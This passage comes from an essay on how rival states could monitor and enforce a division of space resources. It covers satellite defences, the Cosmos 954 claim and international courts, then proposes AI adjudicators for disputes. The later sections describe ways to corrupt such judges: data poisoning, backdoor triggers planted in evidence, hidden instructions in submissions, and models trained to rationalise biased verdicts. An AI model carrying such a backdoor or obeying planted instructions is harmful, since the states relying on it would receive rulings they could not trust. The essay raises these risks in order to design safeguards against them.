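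China was never a party to the bilateral treaties, so the old clauses would serve only as precedents for a US–China agreement. CSIS suggests that the two countries could discuss restraint in interfering with sensitive satellites. When the leaders of the United States, China and Russia met on 19 November, they promised dialogue on nuclear risks but announced no concrete arms control agreement (Kang, in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*).

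Gleason and Riesbeck consider a separate non-interference agreement that would stay in force even if an arms treaty ended. They think negotiators might have to name the satellites it protects. Naming them would be easier for a space agreement than for satellites that spy on missile bases, since many of the sensors could be new, civilian and jointly owned. Gleason and Riesbeck also expect a binding ban to slow commanders, who would have to consult their lawyers before attacking. The delay might prevent a rash attack in a crisis, but it is unlikely to stop a government that has already decided to break the main agreement.

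Such a ban would also require states to publicly disclose attacks on their satellites, because an adjudicator cannot rule on an attack that the victim keeps secret. In 2020 the United States generally did not disclose such attacks, partly because doing so might reveal what its sensors could detect.

### Would the defences hold?

Destroying satellites one at a time is a poor strategy against a large constellation of cheap ones. China placed 384 satellites in orbit in 2025, up from 40 in 2016, and the DIA says China's low-orbit satellites can photograph any point on Earth within 30 minutes. If an attacker destroyed half of the satellites at random, the wait would rise to roughly an hour. With nine-tenths destroyed, the constellation could still photograph each point about every five hours, which is often enough to notice a mine.

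Having many satellites does not protect against an attack that affects all of them at once. A nuclear explosion could do this, as could an attack that exploits a flaw in shared software. Viasat's attackers reached tens of thousands of modems through one management system. A constellation built by several makers, with separate control centres and different software, would be safer but would cost more and be harder to run.

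A replacement satellite can already reach orbit quickly if it and its rocket are ready. In September 2023, the US Space Force launched a small satellite 27 hours after giving the order. This defence requires working launch sites, which a dominant actor might control or destroy. It also works only near Earth. A fuel-efficient trip to the middle of the asteroid belt takes about fifteen months, during which a factory that doubled in size every month would grow about 33,000-fold, so spare sensors would have to be there before the attack.

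Putting sensors far from Earth also protects them. A missile can reach low orbit in minutes, but a craft sent to attack a telescope in the asteroid belt would take months, and today's ground-based lasers could not harm it. But the telescope still has to send its findings to Earth, and only a few very large antennas can receive such faint signals. NASA's main network for this has three sites. An attacker could disable the antennas instead of the telescope, so the parties would need many receivers in several countries. A remote telescope may also have no other sensors nearby whose data could reveal an approaching craft or contradict a false report.

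The parties could also station guard satellites beside their most valuable sensors. France, Germany, India and Japan have started or expressed interest in programmes for such "bodyguard" satellites, according to Samson and Brett. A guard that can push away an intruder can probably attack other satellites too, so rivals may see it as a weapon. Joint control would reduce that fear but give a violator one more thing to capture.

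### Treating a blind spot as a breach

Since none of these defences is reliable, an agreement could make the loss of observation itself a violation. If the sensors watching a party's mines stopped working, inspectors would not have to prove what happened during the gap. The ABM Treaty's ban on deliberate concealment was a limited version of this, because hiding even a legal object could be a breach. The rule would remove much of the reason to blind a sensor, provided somebody could punish the violation.

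Two roughly equal powers can do that. If China blinded American sensors, the United States could suspend its own limits, speed up its own industry, or blind Chinese sensors in return. Each side depends on its satellites, so it would lose something by starting the exchange. In the earlier example, if the rule made detection and an adverse ruling certain, and the enforcer had a 20% chance of succeeding, the probability of enforcement would rise from about 11% to 20%.

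In the same example, though, even perfect detection and rulings could not save the deal once a dominant actor had cut the enforcer's chance to 5%. The dominant actor might not care if the others blinded its satellites, because it could replace them or do without them. The others would know it had broken the rule but might be unable to do anything about it.

If losing sight of the other side released a party from its obligations, a party that wanted to leave could sabotage its own sensors and blame its rival. The deception might last long enough for it to leave, since Western governments took eleven weeks to publicly blame Russia for the Viasat attack. To remove this temptation, the agreement could treat lost sight as grounds for release only if jointly owned sensors failed too.

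Accidents are a bigger problem while the parties are still equal. Suppose 200 sensors each have a 2% chance of failing suddenly in any year. A rule that treated every failure as a violation would cause about four false alarms a year. Requiring three failures in the same week would reduce false alarms from independent accidents to about one every 270 years, but an attacker could then disable two sensors at a time without triggering the rule.

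But real failures are not always independent. In February 2022, a solar storm brought down about 40 of the 49 Starlink satellites SpaceX had just launched. Outsiders can also cause trouble. A pro-Russian hacker group called for an attack on ICEYE, a Finnish company that had agreed to supply radar images for Ukraine, but published the address of a European Space Agency website.

The most dangerous mistake would involve satellites that also warn of nuclear attack. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits?* notes that if someone blinds an early-warning satellite, intelligence analysts could suspect an attack is under way. BISI's *Assessing Strategic Risks after the Expiration of New START* adds that such fears increase the pressure to launch nuclear weapons before they can be destroyed. If the same satellites also monitored a space agreement, a fault in one of them could turn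 a dispute about asteroids into a nuclear crisis. Using separate sensors for the agreement and ruling out automatic retaliation would both reduce this risk.

A safer version would require the accused party to admit a replacement sensor or an inspector by a deadline after a sensor failed. Only refusal would count as a violation, so an accident alone could not break the agreement. The deadline would have to be short, because a plant that doubled every month would quadruple in sixty days. Beyond the Moon, a replacement sensor could take longer than that to arrive unless it was already nearby.

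## How space disputes are settled now

Suppose a sensor photographs an undeclared mine on an asteroid, and the owner says it is a research station. International law offers four main ways to settle such a dispute, and each depends at some point on the accused state's cooperation.

### Talks and compensation

For settling disputes, the Outer Space Treaty provides only for the Article IX consultations mentioned earlier. *Navigating Disputes Beyond Earth* (Farooqui, Qureshi and colleagues, 2026) describes these as a political process that does not end in a legal ruling.

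Even an apparently simple question of fact can go unanswered. In December 2021, China complained to the UN that its space station had needed to dodge Starlink satellites twice that year. The United States replied that there had been no significant risk of collision. An independent analyst with good tracking data could probably have worked out who was right, but neither government had to agree to use one.

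The *Convention on the International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1972), usually called the Liability Convention, has a more formal procedure. It covers death, injury, and lost or damaged property. If a satellite damages an aircraft in flight or anything on the ground, the launching state must pay even if nobody was careless. If the damage happens in space, the state pays only if it was at fault. A state that mined more than its agreed share of an asteroid would probably owe nothing under the convention, because breaking a quota does not damage anyone's property.

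Governments present claims through diplomats. If they can't settle within a year after the claimant gives notice that it has submitted its evidence, either side can demand a three-member Claims Commission. Each side appoints one member, and together they choose the chair or ask the UN Secretary-General to choose one. If one side refuses to appoint its member, the chair decides the case alone, so the accused state cannot block the commission.

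The commission's decision is binding only if both parties have agreed that it will be. Otherwise it is a recommendation that they must "consider in good faith" but need not follow.

While states were finishing the convention in 1971, Canada proposed a clause that would let any party accept binding decisions in advance, according to a United Nations report. The UN General Assembly instead noted in a 1971 resolution that a state could declare, when it joined, that it would accept such decisions, but only in relation to states that had done the same. A UK government list of the convention's parties includes Austria's declaration. The United States, Russia and China have not made one.

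The procedure is also slow for anything that grows quickly. A year of talks, up to six months to find a chair, and a year for the decision can add up to two and a half years. In that time, an industrial plant that doubled every month would grow about a billionfold if it had enough rock to use as raw material.

### Cosmos 954

No state has convened a Claims Commission. Canada came closest after Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite powered by a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada on 24 January 1978. Canada's statement of claim, reprinted in JAXA's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), describes debris in the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan. All but two of the recovered fragments were radioactive, some lethally. The Soviet Union had not warned Canada that the satellite was coming down, and took months to answer questions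 about the reactor.

Canadian forces and nuclear officials searched until October, at a cost of almost 14 million Canadian dollars. Canada claimed only $6,041,174.70. *After the Fall* (Schwartz and Berlin, 1982) explains that the claim left out the cost of American help, as well as wages and equipment that Canada would have paid for anyway. Canada also did not ask for interest on its losses. The convention normally allows a year to make a claim, and Canada's is dated 23 January 1979, one day before the anniversary of the crash.

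The two governments held three negotiating sessions in 1980 and signed a settlement in April 1981. The Soviet Union agreed to pay $3 million, about half the claim and a fifth of the search cost, without expressly admitting liability.

Canada had reserved the right to go to a commission but never did, and it had little reason to expect more from one. The Soviet Union had not agreed to be bound, so Canada would still have had to negotiate after a favourable award. Canada could also have lost on the law. It argued that radioactive debris counted as damage to property because it made land unfit for use, and that the satellite's entry was itself a violation of sovereignty. Schwartz and Berlin thought the second argument was extremely weak.

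The main facts were not in dispute. The Soviet Union admitted that the debris was its own, so a more accurate investigator would have changed little. Collisions in orbit are harder to settle. In February 2009, a dead Russian satellite hit a working American satellite owned by Iridium, and no one filed a claim under the convention. Farooqui and colleagues attribute this partly to the difficulty of proving fault and partly to diplomatic sensitivity. Azcárate Ortega adds in *AI in Outer Space* (Bharadwaj and Azcárate Ortega, 2026) that fault will become harder to assign when an AI system supplied by another company helps to steer a satellite.

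### Judges who need an invitation

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) is the UN's main court, and its judgments bind the states involved. But it can hear a dispute only if both states have consented. They can agree to bring a particular case, sign a treaty that sends disputes to the court, or declare in advance that they accept its jurisdiction over a broad range of cases. Of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, only Britain has such a declaration in force. The Outer Space Treaty has no clause sending disputes to the court.

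In 1974, France withdrew its declaration accepting the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice while Australia and New Zealand were suing it there over nuclear tests in the Pacific. The court later ended both cases without deciding whether the tests were lawful, because France had said it would stop testing in the atmosphere.

States that do consent could instead use the Permanent Court of Arbitration (PCA), which helps set up and run tribunals for particular disputes. Its *Optional Rules for Arbitration of Disputes Relating to Outer Space Activities* (2011) are open to companies as well as governments, and a tribunal's award is final and binding.

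The rules would suit a dispute over an asteroid mine. The tribunal can appoint scientific experts. It can order a party to preserve evidence or refrain from an activity until the case is over. If the accused party stops responding, the tribunal can continue without it.

It can also appoint a *confidentiality adviser*, who examines secret evidence and answers specific questions about it without showing it to the other party or the arbitrators. For example, an adviser could confirm that a classified satellite image shows a mine, without revealing how sharp the image is. The adviser is a human version of the sealed AI inspector described earlier, with the same weakness that the losing side cannot check the work.

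But Wolters Kluwer's *The 10 Year Anniversary of the PCA Outer Space Rules* found that the rules had seen little uptake in the space industry after almost ten years, and Farooqui and colleagues report that there is still no publicly known case under them. Companies can already use general commercial arbitration, as the British satellite company Avanti did when it won damages from SpaceX in 2011 over a delayed launch.

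### Winning an award and collecting it

Under the New York Convention of 1958, a private company that wins an arbitration award can ask courts in more than 160 countries to seize the loser's property. A state with the same complaint lacks this option. The threat of seizure makes it much harder for the loser to refuse to pay, but it may not be enough if the loser is a government.

In 2005 Antrix, the commercial arm of India's space agency, agreed to build and launch satellites and lease capacity on them to Devas, a start-up. Antrix cancelled the deal in 2011 after the Indian government decided it needed the radio spectrum itself. In 2015 a tribunal of the International Chamber of Commerce ordered Antrix to pay Devas $562.5 million plus interest.

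Eleven years later, the two sides were still in court over that award. Antrix had Devas liquidated in India on the ground that the company was set up for fraud, and the Delhi High Court annulled the award in 2022, relying heavily on the fraud findings. Dutch judges were not persuaded, because they found that Devas had not had a fair chance to defend itself in the liquidation. In March 2026 the Dutch Supreme Court left in place a ruling that allows collection in the Netherlands (Mondaq's *Devas v. Antrix*).

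In August an American appeals court also upheld confirmation of the award, but told a lower court to consider whether the Indian annulment changes anything. Devas's lawyers say the claim now exceeds $2 billion with interest (Mishra, in *US court upholds Devas award enforcement against Antrix; claim tops $2 bn*).

Investors in Devas brought separate cases against India itself. An American court confirmed a $101 million award to Deutsche Telekom on 30 September (The Indian Express, *US court upholds $101m Deutsche Telekom award over failed Devas-Antrix satellite deal*). Britain's Court of Appeal refused to let other investors enforce an award of more than €195 million, because India was entitled to sovereign immunity (Thyagarajan, 2026, *UK Court of Appeal rejects Devas investors’ plea to enforce €195 million*). The PCA's space rules would not fully remove this obstacle. A state that agrees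 to arbitrate under them gives up its immunity from the tribunal's jurisdiction, but its property stays immune unless it explicitly waives that protection too.

These creditors have assets to pursue because India and its companies own property in countries whose courts they do not control. A dominant actor could instead keep most of its wealth in factories beyond Earth, where no court can seize it. If one state won an award against another over shares of the solar system, enforcement might depend on diplomacy, as Farooqui and colleagues note of such awards in general.

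### When a great power loses

In April 1984 Nicaragua sued the United States at the ICJ for mining its harbours and supporting armed rebels. The United States had accepted the court's general jurisdiction in 1946 and promised six months' notice before ending that acceptance. Three days before Nicaragua sued, the US government announced that its acceptance no longer covered disputes with Central American states, with immediate effect. The court ruled that the six months' notice still applied. The United States then withdrew from the case and, in October 1985, gave notice that it was ending its acceptance altogether.

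The ICJ ruled against the United States anyway in June 1986, ordering it to stop its unlawful acts and pay compensation. Under the UN Charter, a state that wins at the ICJ can ask the Security Council to enforce the judgment. Nicaragua did, and the United States vetoed the resolution. A new Nicaraguan government on better terms with Washington dropped the case in 1991, without having received any compensation under the judgment.

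China consented to arbitration in 1996 when it joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which lets one party bring many kinds of dispute against another. In 2013 the Philippines used this procedure to challenge China's claims in the South China Sea. China refused to take part and denied that the tribunal had jurisdiction, partly because in 2006 it had opted out of arbitration over maritime boundaries. The tribunal went ahead and ruled in July 2016 that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to resources across most of the sea. China called the award null and void, and its coast guard has continued to obstruct Philippine vessels in the disputed waters.

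Both great powers had consented years before the disputes, when they may not have expected to be defendants in cases so important to them. Parties to an early space agreement would give the same kind of advance consent. In these cases, it led to rulings that the defendants had tried to prevent, but it did not make them obey.

But the record is better than these two cases suggest. States carry out most of the ICJ's final judgments, including some about territory, though often slowly or incompletely. Libya withdrew from the Aouzou Strip within months of losing it to Chad in 1994. Nigeria handed the oil-rich Bakassi peninsula to Cameroon several years after a 2002 judgment.

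Great powers sometimes comply too. In November 2003 the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled against American steel tariffs, and President George W. Bush lifted them less than a month later. China dropped its export quotas on rare earths after losing a WTO case in 2014. Russia boycotted an arbitration over its seizure of a Greenpeace ship and at first refused to pay the Netherlands the award of roughly €5.4 million. In 2019 it paid €2.7 million to settle, about half the award. Canada also got about half of what it claimed for Cosmos 954.

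This compliance rate offers only limited reassurance to the parties to a space agreement. It partly reflects which disputes reach judges, because states that would never accept defeat tend to withhold consent. In the great-power cases, states also gave up fairly little by complying or risked heavy losses by refusing. The European Union, for example, had been ready to impose tariffs on more than $2 billion of American exports if the United States kept its steel tariffs. A dominant actor would have far more to gain from defiance than the United States did from steel tariffs, and far less to fear from retaliation.

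The United States later objected to how the WTO's appeals body decided cases and blocked the appointment of new members. Since December 2019 the body has had too few members to hear appeals. If a court needs a powerful state's cooperation to keep working, that state can therefore avoid unwelcome rulings without openly disobeying one.

### What a better judge could change

A faster, cheaper and more trusted judge would help where governments disagree about facts. It could have calculated the risk to China's space station in 2021, and perhaps established who was at fault in the 2009 collision. The ICJ took 26 months to rule on Nicaragua's case, and the South China Sea tribunal took almost 42. A ruling within days could come while a forbidden factory was still small enough to stop. That speed is the main attraction of an AI judge, provided both sides would accept its findings.

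None of this would have changed the outcome for Nicaragua. In the earlier example, replacing the adjudicator with a perfect judge would raise the probability of enforcement from about 11% to 16%. Against a dominant actor, the probability would rise only from 2.8% to 4%. That is still below the 7.5% needed for the deal to hold, even with a ruinous penalty and a cautious violator. With the same penalty and violator, a perfect judge would save the deal only if the enforcer's chance of success was between about 9% and 13%.

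That calculation may understate the value of a good judge, because it assumes that the ruling doesn't affect the enforcer's chance of success. Hesitant governments are more likely to join a coalition to punish a violator if they trust the finding that it broke the rules, and the WTO works partly by ruling on which retaliation is justified. But the coalition would still have to be strong enough to hurt the violator, and a state that has outgrown all the others combined could keep building even if it accepted the finding.

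## AI adjudicators that rival states could accept

An AI judge could rule within days, but the losing side will look for reasons to reject the ruling, and it will have a good one if the other side built or chose the judge. In Forethought's paper on early deals, Moorhouse suggests settling everything about the judge before the dispute arises. In his example, two people bet on whether moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts, is roughly correct. They agree in advance on an AI model, which may not exist yet, on the question they will ask it and when, and on the tests it must pass first. The model then decides for one of them or nullifies the deal.

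The option to nullify would have to change for a space agreement. When a model cancels a wager because it can't decide, Ava and Ben both keep their money, but cancelling a division of the solar system would free the violator from its obligations, which is what it wanted. A refusal to decide should therefore leave the agreement in force and lead to another step, such as a joint inspection of the site.

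Moorhouse thinks an AI might be more impartial than a person because it has no personal relationship with the parties, its biases may be easier to see and audit, and it may already have a reputation for answering many similar questions fairly. But an AI has a developer, and some government has power over that developer. Human judges can also be inconsistent and biased. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) cites research that found substantial variation between judges on similar cases. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) cites one study in which judges favoured people from their own ethnic group, and another in which favourable decisions fell by 6.55% when the temperature rose by 10°F.

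The point about auditing is the most persuasive. It is easy to make a model decide the same case a thousand times with the countries' names swapped, which nobody can do with a human judge. Reputation would help less, because a good record on small disputes may not predict how a model will rule when the solar system is at stake.

### A trench near the lunar south pole

The following procedure for disputes between states is only an illustration, because Moorhouse does not work one out. Suppose an agreement gives the United States and China separate mining zones near the lunar south pole, with annual quotas. Each country may remove material outside its zone only in "quantities appropriate" for research, a phrase adapted from the 1979 Moon Agreement, which neither country has joined. A jointly owned orbiter photographs a new trench two kilometres outside the American zone, and about 60 tonnes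 of icy soil are missing. China calls this mining, but the American company that dug the trench says it was studying how the ice formed.

1. When they sign the agreement, the parties choose a model and freeze it by recording a fingerprint of its weights, software and instructions. Either could push for a model that it has secretly influenced, or later press the developer to release a biased update. The agreement should therefore name an exact version. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, propose "Choice of Model" clauses for commercial contracts and think that a clause without a version number should cover the model's successors too.

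2. They agree on a standard question with three possible answers: the accused broke the rule, it did not, or the evidence doesn't settle the matter. Whoever drafts the question could gain an advantage through its wording, or by making the other side carry the burden of proof.

3. After a complaint, each side has two weeks to assemble its images, measurements and mission plans. They exchange fingerprints of their files before revealing the contents, so neither can tailor its evidence to the other's. A party could still leave out damaging records, forge helpful ones, or hide instructions to the model in a long document.

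4. Each side runs the frozen model on its own computers an agreed number of times, using identical files. Half of the runs present China's case first, and some exchange the countries' names. Without an agreed number, a party could keep trying until it won. If the model favoured the United States in 40% of runs, five secret attempts would give a 92% chance of at least one favourable ruling to show the world. A party could also tamper with its own runs, so the two sides would need a third set from a jointly guarded machine.

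5. The model gives reasons and cites the evidence for each. A party that had secretly biased the model could also have trained it to justify its verdicts with respectable arguments.

6. The loser has 30 days to appeal to a second model and get its decision, on limited grounds such as forged evidence. A guilty party could appeal just to gain time. But if digging has to stop during the case, an accuser could use false complaints to shut down a rival's mine.

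7. A joint panel of people can overrule the verdict. If either country's members can do this alone, the accused has a veto. If both countries' members must agree, the panel will correct only those mistakes that the winner admits.

The whole case would take about six weeks, compared with almost 42 months for the South China Sea tribunal. A plant that doubled every month would grow less than threefold in six weeks. Much of the time saved comes from the deadlines, which human arbitrators could probably also meet in a single case. AI would make more of a difference if complaints were arising from hundreds of robotic mines at once.

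### How language models have judged so far

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) make the most direct comparison between an AI and human judges. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. It was a simulated appeal in a war-crimes case, based on a real one from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The four versions of the case varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent.

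Sympathy for the defendant influenced the human judges more than precedent did. The reverse was true of GPT-4o and of the law students in the original experiment. Tech.co's *Study*, a trade-press account, reports that GPT-4o followed precedent more than 90% of the time and the students about 85%.

Posner and Saran also tried to make GPT-4o judge more like a person. According to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary they had the AI model Claude write, they asked GPT-4o to predict how a panel of judges would rule and told it outright to consider sympathy. GPT-4o still dismissed sympathy as legally irrelevant. Posner and Saran regard this rigidity as a serious limitation in a judge, but two rival states might see it as an advantage, since neither would want the ruling to depend on which country seemed more sympathetic.

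In an April 2026 lecture, Posner described a further experiment in which human judges and AI models had to decide which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. The judges were inconsistent and sometimes made legal or factual errors, while the models applied the rules consistently and made no mistakes, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

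These results probably show AI judges at their best, because the law in both experiments pointed towards an answer. AI judges have done less well in closer cases. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) collected 500 hard questions from real cases, each with two parties and competing arguments, and put each question to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 several times. All three models sometimes changed their answer about which party should win, even with the randomness setting at zero. These models date from 2024 and newer ones may be steadier, but the test shows why the lunar procedure needs many runs.

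An AI adjudicator's verdict can also depend on how the question is worded. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) tested models on the ordinary meaning of legal language and found that slight changes to a question's format could lead to very different conclusions. It warns that parties with an interest in the outcome could exploit this. Agreeing on the wording in advance stops either side from choosing a favourable version after the dispute begins, but the answer can still be arbitrary. A safer rule would be to ask the question in, say, 20 agreed ways and treat the case as undecided if the verdict changed with the wording.

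The instructions before the question also affect the result. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu 2026), 20 frontier models played jurors in controversial American criminal cases and made 432,000 decisions. Emotional appeals by the defendant could backfire, as they can with human jurors. The political ideology assigned to a juror strongly affected how severely it judged. A state that could add a few lines to an adjudicator's instructions might therefore change its verdicts without touching the model.

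### Do models favour a country?

Chinese negotiators would have some reason to distrust the models available now. *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (2026) tested how often models pick out a country as uncooperative, using eight functions of the UN Security Council, and compared the results with a baseline meant to be unbiased. For six of the eight functions, every model chose China more often than the baseline implied. Every model also showed a mild bias against Russia in three of the eight, while the results for France varied by model. How much of this is bias depends on whether the baseline is right. But if the bias is real and every model shares it, a vote among those models would not remove it.

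A developer's nationality may affect an AI's judgments less than one would expect. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) found no significant link between the country where a model was developed and any of three measures of its fairness as a judge. *Poli-Bias* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5, an American model, score other models' answers about international conflicts for bias, then had GLM-4.7, a Chinese model, score the same answers. The two judges ranked the models consistently and supported the same main conclusions. Hiding the countries' names changed the scores only slightly.

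That is encouraging for anyone who wants American and Chinese models to judge together, but scoring answers for a study is very different from ruling on a case in which the government of the model's developer is a party. Hiding the countries' names would do little in the lunar case, because a model could probably recognise each country from its spacecraft and landing sites.

### AI arbitration in construction disputes

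In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit that administers private arbitration, released an AI arbitrator for construction disputes. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, describes it as the first tool from a major arbitral institution that generates awards. The AAA trained it on more than 1,500 past construction awards. It handles only two-party cases that rely entirely on documents, and both parties have to opt in.

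According to Gorer's *AI Arbitration* (2026), the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator reviews the submissions, identifies the issues, summarises the case and drafts an award. The Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) states that the parties first check that the AI has understood their submissions. A human arbitrator then revises the result if necessary and authorises the award.

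There is little evidence of how well the system works. As of March 2026 it had not issued any awards, partly because both sides have to agree to use it, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). A fact sheet from the American Arbitration Association (2025) advertises time savings of 20–25% and cost savings of at least 35%, but if no cases had been completed, these figures cannot be based on them.

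A few months is too short to call the system a failure. Still, private companies did not rush to use it, even though their disputes were ordinary, a human arbitrator checked every award, and courts could enforce it. Rival governments would probably be more cautious. They could usefully copy the system's practice of letting each side correct the AI's summary before the AI decides anything. In the lunar case, this might reveal that the model had confused the weight of the soil with the weight of the ice in it.

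### One judge, several judges or a fact-finder

The two countries could train a single model together. Both would know what data went into it, and neither would have to accept a judge that the other had built. But each would have engineers inside the project who might plant a bias, and a single flaw would affect every ruling. They would also have to share knowledge about training AI, which the country with the better AI might refuse to do. A joint model would be more acceptable if it were well behind the most advanced systems, but those systems could then fool it more easily.

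If rival states used a panel of their own models, they wouldn't need to train one together. They might choose one American model, one Chinese model, and one from a third country, and follow the majority. If each model is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong only 2.8% of the time. But suppose each model is still wrong 10% of the time, and a shared flaw makes all three wrong together in 8% of cases, with the rest of their errors independent. The majority will then be wrong about 8% of the time, so the panel is only slightly better than one model.

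The second case may be closer to reality. Arbel and Hoffman found that today's models make strongly correlated errors, at least when interpreting contracts. They conclude that a panel makes a result easier to replicate and contest but does not provide independent verification. They also recommend a rule for ties and abstentions, because their own panel, which required a strict majority, gave no answer on 8 of 119 contracts.

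If the American and Chinese models always ruled for their own countries, the third model would decide every case, and both governments would concentrate on influencing it. A two-model panel that had to be unanimous would never find a violation, so the chance of an adverse ruling in the earlier formula would be zero, as would the enforcement probability. But if the American model did rule against the United States, the American government could hardly dismiss the verdict as Chinese propaganda. Publishing each model's vote would preserve that advantage under any voting rule.

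The most modest design would use AI only to find facts. In the lunar case, it might report that an American rover had removed 55 to 65 tonnes of soil over three weeks and that the soil had gone to a processing plant. People would then decide whether this counted as research.

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) offers some support for this division of labour. It tested language models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. GPT-4.1 was more than 97% accurate at extracting formal information such as dates, parties and procedural steps. But all the models were severely deficient in legal analysis, and the judges who assessed their work said some of it looked professional until they read it carefully. GPT-4.1 is well over a year old, and finding a date in a document is much easier than resolving conflicting readings from two countries'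 sensors.

A fact-finder would help most if the agreement left little to interpret. A finding of 55 to 65 tonnes would settle the case if the rule allowed five tonnes a year outside each zone, but it would only better inform the diplomats' argument if the rule allowed "quantities appropriate" for research. Rival states could probably accept a panel of models that measured compliance with numerical limits sooner than any AI with the power to interpret a treaty. They could then use the panel's record to decide whether to give it wider powers.

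### Bias, persuasion and vague terms

Models from different countries may still share the same views, because developers train them on much of the same text. A state could also try to influence that text. At a panel at Harvard Law School, a speaker described research showing that people can cheaply plant material online that changes what models later produce. One response is to train the adjudicator on documents that both sides have selected, then test it on invented disputes with the countries' names swapped. The test would expose a general prejudice against China, but it would be less likely to catch a false claim about one technical question that the testers didn't think to ask.

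A hidden loyalty would be harder to find, since it might affect only rare cases. A party could trigger it through the evidence it submits, perhaps with a particular serial number. To prevent this, a separate system could rewrite all the evidence in a standard form before the adjudicator saw it, removing unusual phrases and irrelevant details. But the trigger might be a fact that the adjudicator needs, such as the location of the trench. Including models from both countries would then protect better, because a loyalty planted in one would probably be absent from the other.

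Freezing a model creates another weakness, because a party with a copy can rehearse against it. It could test a million versions of its argument and submit the one that works best, or plan a violation it knows the model will excuse. Predictability also helps honest parties, who can check what the rules allow before they dig. The AAA already offers a simulator that predicts an outcome from one side's submission. But the state with more computing power and better AI would gain the most from rehearsal, and it might also be the dominant actor that the agreement has to restrain.

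A judge should listen to arguments without letting the better advocate win every close case. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, designed a way to measure how far an advocate's quality affects an AI judge's decision. They had stronger and weaker AI advocates argue each side of 15 cases on which appeal judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Earlier research they cite found that larger models and models built to reason step by step are harder to persuade. It also found that models are easier to persuade on subjective questions than on objective ones, which is another argument for numerical limits.

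The parties could make rehearsing arguments against the AI adjudicator less useful by approving ten models and drawing one at random after both sides had sealed their evidence. An argument that fooled one of the ten would succeed 10% of the time. If the models' errors were strongly correlated, an argument would be more likely to fool several of them, and one that fooled five would succeed half the time. Short submissions of equal length would also help, because language models acting as judges can favour longer answers.

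None of these measures keeps the adjudicator from becoming outdated. A model that the parties froze before the AI transition might have to judge arguments written by systems many generations ahead of it. If they replaced it with a newer model, they would have to agree on the replacement when one side was much stronger and could demand a judge it liked. This seems to be the most serious objection to a frozen adjudicator, but it matters much less in early disputes, while the two sides' AI systems are still comparable.

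Vague terms would remain difficult even with an honest, up-to-date model. Arbel and Hoffman provide the best evidence that AI can help. They removed a negotiated term from real contracts, described a situation in which the term would matter, and asked readers to predict what it said. Ordinary people were right about half the time (twice as often as chance), lawyers 59% of the time, and language models 88% of the time. The models were nearly perfect when the missing term was commercially normal but only about 60% accurate when the parties had chosen something unusual.

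The lower figure is probably the better guide for space. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about how deals work, and there are no earlier divisions of the solar system to learn from. Negotiators also often leave a phrase vague because they disagree about what it should mean, which leaves no shared intention for a model to recover.

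Arbel and Hoffman expect parties to a contract to run their chosen model before they sign, to see how it would fill the gaps. The United States and China could likewise ask the model whether 5, 60 or 500 tonnes would count as "quantities appropriate" for research, and rewrite the clause if either disliked the answers. But they might also notice that they disagree and say nothing, to save the deal. Rizner, a former practising lawyer who works on legal software, argues that choosing a model means choosing among competing philosophies of contract. If so, some of the negotiation over vague terms would become a negotiation over which model to use.

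Some critics would reject an AI's interpretation even if it were accurate. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that even if an AI correctly predicted how a good human judge would rule, its prediction would still come from correlations, such as patterns of syntax in legal texts. That may matter a great deal to a defendant facing prison, but states might care less, provided they had agreed to the method and could predict its results.

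Posner's objection to AI judges in close calls is more practical. According to the University of Chicago Law School's account of his lecture, he would rather have a person toss the coin, so that others could dispute the result. The United States and China could instead agree in advance on a compromise for undecided cases, such as deducting half of the disputed 60 tonnes from the American quota. That would settle an isolated dispute easily, but a party could exploit the rule by deliberately digging a hundred doubtful trenches and keeping half of what it took.

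## Automated retaliation, self-binding systems and joint enforcers

A ruling does not affect a violator until somebody enforces it, and the wronged party may be afraid to. Retaliation is expensive and dangerous, and it may achieve nothing once the violation has succeeded. A violator that expects its victim to hesitate is harder to deter. AI might help by carrying out the penalty without waiting for the victim's government to decide. Alternatively, the parties could build the penalty into the machines that a violator would need.

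Nobody has built any of the first four designs in this table for a space agreement. The fifth, mutual sabotage, is a proposal about AI development and is included for comparison.

| Design | Trigger | Action | Who controls it | What makes it credible | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic retaliation | The other side breaks the agreement | A penalty sized to the violation | Each party's own AI | Leaders can't back down | False alarms, escalation, a target too strong to hurt |
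| Self-binding | The owner breaks the agreement | Damage to the owner's assets | An AI that the owner builds but can't overrule | The owner would lose more than it gained | A hidden off switch, assets out of reach |
| Licensed machines | Nobody renews a licence | The machines stop | Whoever signs the licences | Stopping them takes no attack | Unlicensed machines, broken locks, blackmail |
| Joint enforcer | Any party breaks the agreement | Force | A body the parties build together | It is stronger than any one party | Capture by its designers, updaters or suppliers |
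| Mutual sabotage | A rival nears dominance in AI | Cyberattacks, then perhaps bombs | Each state | The saboteur's survival is at stake | Poor visibility, protected targets, war |

### Promises written in code

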